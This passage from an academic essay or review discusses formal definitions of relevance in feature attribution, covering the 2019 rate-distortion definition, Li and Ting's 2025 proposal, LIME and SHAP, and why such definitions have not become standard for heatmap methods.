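In 2019, Macdonald and colleagues complained that nobody had formally defined relevance. Li and Ting made much the same claim about feature attribution in 2025. Their review of earlier work covers LIME, SHAP and related methods, but doesn't discuss the rate-distortion definition or abductive explanations.

Li and Ting describe their definition more modestly than their claim suggests. They present it as suited to understanding a model on the kind of data it normally receives, and acknowledge that LIME and the usual versions of SHAP are meant for understanding the model across all possible inputs. They think this second objective has limited practical use. Someone who wants to know how a model reacts to a faulty sensor might disagree, and would need a different definition.

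The 2019 definition had some influence. Macdonald and colleagues developed another solver for it in 2021. Kutyniok, who helped write the 2019 paper, included the definition and its later extension to other input representations in an overview of the mathematics of AI. Izza and colleagues, from the logic-based tradition, adapted the idea to decision trees. But the definition hasn't become a standard that new heatmap proposals have to meet or argue against.

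Nobody seems to have studied why, but computational difficulty is one of several plausible explanations. It led even Macdonald and colleagues to use a heuristic. A developer who has to rely on a heuristic anyway may see little reason to give up a familiar one, especially if convenience and popularity matter as much as the survey suggests.

Researchers' incentives may also play a part. The 2019 and 2025 papers each introduced a definition together with a method designed to satisfy it. This is a natural way to show that a definition is practical, but rivals who adopt the definition are then judged by a standard that suits someone else's method. Moshkovitz and colleagues want reviewers to treat a well-formulated problem as a substantial contribution by itself, which would make it easier to publish a definition without a new method.

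A formal definition can become popular, at least when it comes with convenient software, as Shapley values did with SHAP. But people still use the scores to answer questions the definition doesn't cover, such as what would happen if a feature changed slightly.
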